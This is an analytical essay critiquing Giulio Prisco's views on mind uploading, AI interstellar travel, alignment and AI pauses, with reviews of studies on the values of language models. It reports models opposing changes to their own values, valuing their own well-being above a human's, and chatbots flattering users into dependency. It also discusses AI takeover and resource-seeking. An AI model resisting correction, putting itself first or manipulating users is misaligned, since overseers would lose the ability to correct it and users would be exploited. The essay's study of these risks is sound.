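Prisco called his inner LLM "an accurate statistical representation of the original personality and essence". Researchers can test how accurately a model represents a personality, but no survey can show that it has captured someone's essence. His promise that people will come along depends on the model capturing that essence.

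### Sending people as beams of light

In *The Sacred Road to the Stars*, Prisco (2016) proposed starship crews of human uploads, assisted by AI subsystems. In his plans ten years later, AIs go first and humans may follow.

Prisco described the newer plan to Stock in February 2026. Stock's 1993 book *Metaman* had predicted that a global superorganism of people and machines would spread through the galaxy like dandelion seeds. Stock has since changed his mind. He told Prisco that even traveling forever at the speed of light would reach only 2% of the universe, and that advanced minds would find outer space boring compared with the worlds they could build at the nanoscale. Prisco replied with his plan, in which AIs would build receivers and uploads could travel to them as electromagnetic beams.

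An upload would take about four years to reach Alpha Centauri. The file size would depend on the kind of upload. At one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections, which is probably too little, transmitting a person over a link that carries a billion bits a second would take about nine days. Transmitting a transcript of 50 years of speech, which contains far less data, would take about 13 seconds. Nobody can send data nearly that fast between stars. In either case, the beam would carry a copy, and the original would stay home, like Anna.

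The plan also doesn't address Stock's main point that advanced minds won't want to go. Prisco's better answer is that some individual AI will always want an adventure. That seems plausible, since only one AI needs to go. But an AI that goes for its own reasons may have no interest in building a receiver for humans.

### From "persuaded" to "hope"

Prisco was most confident in April 2023, when he wrote in his Turing Church newsletter that "we will BE our mind children, and they will BE us". In 2024 he found it "very plausible" that AIs would contain modules copied from human minds. By July 2025, in the Turing Church colloquium announcement, he expected people to merge with AIs only "to some degree", though he thought the difference between "us" and "them" would fade. That November he ended his Mindplex article on Starbase by suggesting that "perhaps some" of our grandchildren would upload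 themselves and follow the AIs. By July 2026 he expressed only the "hope" that uploading would let human minds join the journey.

In 2023 Prisco predicted what humans and machines would eventually become, while in 2026 he asked whether minds that began in human bodies would reach the stars, so the difference between the two statements isn't simply a loss of confidence. He also said in May that AI might speed up certain technologies, and he counted uploading among them. Max More, who had once shared the Extropians' short timelines, had grown more cautious and doubted that current AI designs would lead to superintelligence.

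Prisco's promise to individuals has weakened. In March, he said he could identify with the people of the future, who would probably be AIs or hybrids. He had made peace with the idea that in a few centuries "humanity" might mean the same thing as "artificial intelligence". He was also convinced that something of himself would survive, but he presented this as a spiritual conviction, not as a result of the inner LLM. Like his broad use of "we", this use of "humanity" would let his prediction of a merger come true even if nobody ever uploads a mind, so the prediction offers little to people who hoped to be part of that future themselves.

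Stock complains instead that talk of uploading lets people avoid thinking about the next 20 to 30 years. At the December 2025 colloquium he called this "futurizing" and said that many people in the room were guilty of it. He believes that people will be able to upload within 200 years, but he thinks that changes already under way, such as children's emotional bonds with AI companions and society's growing dependence on AI, deserve more attention.

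Prisco accepts some of this. In his review of Stock's book, he called it "an important warning" that constant help from AI companions could leave children less resilient. But he saved his own commentary, which is mostly about starships, for the last chapter, on the cosmic future.

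## Why does he fear stagnation more than AI?

Despite his confidence about AI, Prisco agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares, two of the best-known pessimists, that nobody can solve the alignment problem and that an AI could destroy humanity. He grants both points in his September 2025 Mindplex review of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 2024, he had said in the *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* that he didn't take the fear of AI seriously at all. He thought politicians and the media were spreading it to control people and take their money.

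The book's argument starts with how engineers make an AI. They train a network of billions of numbers rather than writing in its goals, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the AI will want. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) explains the book's comparison with evolution, which favored people who survived and had children but produced people who crave ice cream. In the same way, training an AI to be helpful could produce one that wants something strange. It could kill people without hating them, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else.

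Prisco has a different reason for giving up on alignment. He asks how people could impose their values on beings much smarter than themselves. But alignment is largely about which goals an AI acquires, and his question is about controlling one that already has its own. His own comparison with children shows the difference, since parents can't control their grown children but do influence what kind of people they become.

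David Orban, the futurist who interviewed Prisco about effective accelerationism, thinks there is still time for that kind of influence. In *Superintelligence*, Orban (2026) argues that people must instill benevolence in AI systems while they can still control them, and he wants the largest possible share of resources to go into doing so. Kraus thinks it is still an open question how hard alignment is, partly because AI engineers, unlike evolution, can pause, test what they have made and change it.

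If Prisco is right that alignment is hopeless, he needs another reason to expect a good outcome. He gives two replies to the book, one about compassion and one about ordinary risk.

### Will a superintelligence be compassionate?

Prisco thinks Yudkowsky and Soares imagine something like the "paperclip AI" of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which turns the whole universe into paperclips because that is its only goal. He expects any real superintelligence to have a range of values "not narrower than ours, but wider". He reasons that since the human range includes compassion toward other sentient beings, the wider one will too.

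Bostrom had argued against this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at finding means to an end, which a machine could have whatever the end was. He added that AIs with very different goals would have the same reasons to stay switched on and gather resources, so an AI could be dangerous without being hostile.

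The thesis is only about what is possible, so it counts against Prisco's claim that any superintelligence worthy of the name will have wide values, but leaves open the weaker claim that the AIs people actually build will probably be compassionate. *More Was Possible*, Collier's critical review of the same book, offers some support for the weaker claim. Today's models learn from human writing, which carries human values, and when they have harmed people, the reasons haven't been very alien. A chatbot that flatters its users into dependency, for example, does so because flattery keeps them coming back.

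But compassion might not be enough to protect us. Humans are compassionate, yet they kill tens of billions of farm animals a year. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) draws on this comparison and notes that people give animals they consider sentient much weaker protection than they give each other. Most farmers don't hate chickens, but they care more about other things. A mind with wider values than ours would have more things to care about.

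Lincoln Cannon, a fellow transhumanist, also makes a compassion argument, but it doesn't reassure him. In *AI Apocalypse* (2023), he expects competition among superhuman minds to lead to cooperation, but he thinks Yudkowsky is probably right that humanity faces destruction unless a superintelligence aligned with human values already exists. Superintelligences might cooperate with each other because each has something to offer or something to fear, but humans might have nothing to offer them and no way to threaten them.

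### Do values improve as models get more capable?

No one can test a superintelligence, but researchers can check how values change as current models become more capable. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers gave each outcome a score, with a margin of uncertainty, so that the gap between two scores predicted how often a model would choose one over the other. The better the predictions, the more coherent the model's preferences.

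Larger models were more coherent. The largest ones had circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) less than 1% of the time. The models' values also became more similar as their capability increased.

Prisco would like some of those values, since more capable models were generally more opposed to gaining power by force. But they were also more opposed to having their values changed. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models' values converge because the models share much of their training data. If so, the convergence isn't evidence that intelligence itself leads to any particular values.

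Later work casts doubt on how coherent these values are. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 statements of the same kind and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A model with coherent values should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one when the alternative stays the same. On average across 16 model setups, 59.5% of comparisons kept the right order through all seven versions. The test is strict, since one small dip counts as a failure, and most choices did move in the right direction. Bigger models weren't reliably better. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the time and its smaller Mini version 54.1%.

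The numbers also depend on the model's task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, putting the same questions inside tasks such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another, including lives in different regions, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would turn a rate of ten lives for one into about 25 for one or four for one, depending on the direction.

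*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) could give Prisco more encouragement. It tested 75 model setups on dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group or another. Larger models made choices closer to those of people who had answered similar questions in an earlier experiment, and each tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by about 21%. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times larger. Agreeing with people also doesn't mean having wider compassion than they do. The people in that experiment strongly preferred saving humans to saving pets, and we shouldn't want a superintelligence to favor its own kind over us in the same way.

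A model's training may matter more than its size. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a small model trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They trained one copy further on coding and another on general helpfulness. On 30 English questions about the treatment of animals, the coding copy scored 65.2% and the helpfulness copy 35.7%, though both were the same size. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that about 2,700 such documents also made a model more compassionate toward humans, even though the documents didn't mention them.

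These are small experiments on models far weaker than a superintelligence, but they suggest that developers can teach compassion and can also train it away by accident. That is encouraging for people working on alignment. It is much less helpful to Prisco, who thinks their work can't succeed and whose argument depends on compassion developing along with intelligence.

### The random shooter

Prisco also replies that the mere possibility of disaster is no reason to stop. He writes that a random shooter could kill him tomorrow, but he will still go out.

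The comparison depends on the numbers, and he gives none. Suppose his chance of being shot on a given day is one in 100 million, which is low enough to ignore. If one walk in 100 ended in death, he would be wise to stay home. If building a superintelligence carried a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people, that would mean 80 million expected deaths. Even a one-in-a-million chance would mean 8,000 expected deaths.

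Prisco also risks only himself when he goes for a walk, whereas the people building a superintelligence impose the risk on everyone, including those who would refuse it.

He anticipates part of this objection. He says that one person with money, charisma and future technology could also kill everyone, perhaps with a synthetic plague, and that a superintelligence might help catch that person in time. He is right that a world without superintelligence isn't safe, but the AI has to remove more danger than it adds. If the chance of such a plague were 2% and a superintelligence cut it to 1%, a 1% chance that the AI itself killed everyone would cancel the benefit. AI might also help someone design the plague. And a superintelligence would catch the culprit only if its goals led it to, so this reply depends on the one about compassion.

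### Pauses, bans and outlaws

Prisco also thinks trying to stop AI would make the world more dangerous. The 2023 open letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't quickly agree to a pause, and Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that a pause wasn't enough. In his Turing Church newsletter, Prisco doubted that China would stop too, and he expected even a worldwide ban to drive the research into secrecy. By 2025 he had shortened this to "if AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI."

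Yudkowsky and Soares want to make secrecy difficult. According to Kraus, they propose an international treaty that would shut down research that could lead to superintelligence and monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips. By Prisco's account, they would back it with military force if persuasion failed. Collier says it would be illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and notes that leading laboratories train models on tens of thousands. Prisco's objection is stronger for governments than for terrorists, because a large country might manage to buy, power and hide that many chips, while a criminal gang would struggle to.

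He answers that one very smart person could make a spectacular breakthrough with a single chip, or with none. Yudkowsky and Soares evidently worry about this too, since they want to outlaw any new paper as important as the 2017 one that introduced the design behind today's language models. Such a breakthrough would still be far from a trained superintelligence, but if better methods kept reducing the number of chips needed, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller machines. Collier, who also worries about superintelligence, reports that mainstream AI safety organizations consider the proposal impossible to implement and ruinous for the world economy.

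Prisco's deeper complaint is that "the authorities" are not necessarily wise or honest. This is a reasonable concern, since whoever inspected the world's computers would have enormous power. At the December 2025 Terasem colloquium, he said that even the word "coordination" has authoritarian connotations. But the executives racing to build superintelligence aren't necessarily wise or honest either, and the public can't vote them out. According to the summary in the *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2026), the science fiction writer David Brin suggested a middle course at the same meeting. He would spread power widely and require AIs to have verified identities and reputations, so that people could hold them accountable and AIs could check on each other.

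A worse problem with the slogan about outlaws is that it depends on outlaws being able to control a superintelligence the way they control guns, and Prisco says that nobody will control one. If he's right, outlaws couldn't use a superintelligence any better than a government could, and the good guys would gain nothing by building it first. He could reply that he expects control to fail only in the long term, and that weaker AIs will make useful weapons before then. That is a good reason to keep up on weaker AIs, but not to build a superintelligence.

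### What would be lost by waiting?

Prisco's emphasis suggests that he fears stagnation more than AI, though he doesn't say so explicitly. In 2024 he called recovering a "radically optimistic vision of the future" the most significant challenge facing humanity. In 2026 he wrote that he spends no time worrying about existential risks, and that technology billionaires are pushing important advances that "would otherwise stagnate or never start". He might object to the word "fear", since he says that hope motivates him.

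Prisco misses the optimism of the 1960s and 1990s. In the review, he says he prefers the teenage Yudkowsky, who wanted to reach the singularity as fast as possible and wrote that "any problems beyond that are not ours to solve". Prisco blames the change of mood on "cultural" trends that he declines to discuss, which makes his explanation hard to assess.

Prisco has one very good example of stagnation in the Moon landings. The December 2025 colloquium took place on the anniversary of the last day anyone walked on the Moon, in 1972. Americans had shown that they could get there, but nobody had gone back in the 53 years since. AI isn't stagnating in this way. At the same meeting, Orban presented figures suggesting that the performance of AI agents had been doubling every seven months in early 2025 and was now doubling about every 42 days. So if Prisco has reason to worry about stagnation in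 AI, it's about what would happen after a ban.

*Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* makes this case more fully than Prisco does. Settling other star systems, ending scarcity and protecting civilization from every natural disaster may be too hard for people alone. Without advanced AI, it argues, humanity would stagnate forever and never achieve most of what it could.

The argument works only if the stagnation is perpetual. Unlike extinction, a pause can be reversed if people regret it. Yudkowsky and Soares write in a footnote that life from Earth, including superhuman minds, should eventually fill the stars, but they object to humanity killing itself by "trying to do it next year". Their disagreement with Prisco is partly about timing, although he could point to the Moon landings as a warning that a pause meant to be short can last for decades.

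On the cosmic scale that Prisco prefers, waiting does very little harm. Suppose, again for illustration, that intelligent life could flourish for a billion years. A 1% chance of losing all of it would then be as bad as a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom made this argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), with much the same figure.

It's easier to defend haste on behalf of people alive today. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If a superintelligence would end death, the 80 million expected deaths from a 1% risk of killing everyone would equal about 16 months of ordinary deaths, and waiting longer than that to remove the risk would lose more lives than it saved. Although this calculation assumes that the cure would come as soon as the AI did, and leaves out everyone not yet born, it gives a reason to hurry, which cosmic duty doesn't.

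### One car or two

After reading *Futureproofing Humanity*, Prisco told Robert Geraci that the book seemed to press the gas and the brake at the same time, and that a car driven that way goes nowhere. Geraci replied that there were two cars. He said that one has to keep moving, but people who want more money and power are driving the other, and someone must slow it down.

Prisco insisted that there is only one car and that the good and the bad come together. The bad guys may be too fast and too reckless, he said, but "they are the ones who can drive!" He said that Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman work for him, since they are pushing things in the direction he wants. He admitted that a society where Musk is a trillionaire while many people are really poor doesn't seem healthy. Geraci answered that terrible leaders have never produced good outcomes for their followers or for anyone those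 people encounter.

Both of them overstate their case. Wernher von Braun built rockets for Nazi Germany with the labor of concentration camp prisoners, and later led the team that designed the rocket that took Americans to the Moon. So a man with a terrible record can help achieve something Prisco and many others admire. But the United States used the rocketry without the slave labor, so people can sometimes keep the good and discard the bad.

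Prisco's position has also shifted. In 2024 he wanted AI developed "at full speed without any ifs or buts", and he agreed with e/acc's call to advance in an "even reckless" way. In 2026 he suggests letting the billionaires lead while perhaps persuading them to go "a bit slower and more carefully". This is sensible advice, and in giving it he concedes that speed has drawbacks. But he doesn't explain what would persuade them, and he has already rejected the authorities who could force them to slow down.

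He also suggests that the rest of us might take the wheel at the next gas station. The station stands for milestones he thinks we must reach fast enough, such as an outpost on the Moon or Mars and "real AI". But if real AI soon leads to superintelligence, as he expects, by his own account no human will be able to drive once superintelligence arrives.
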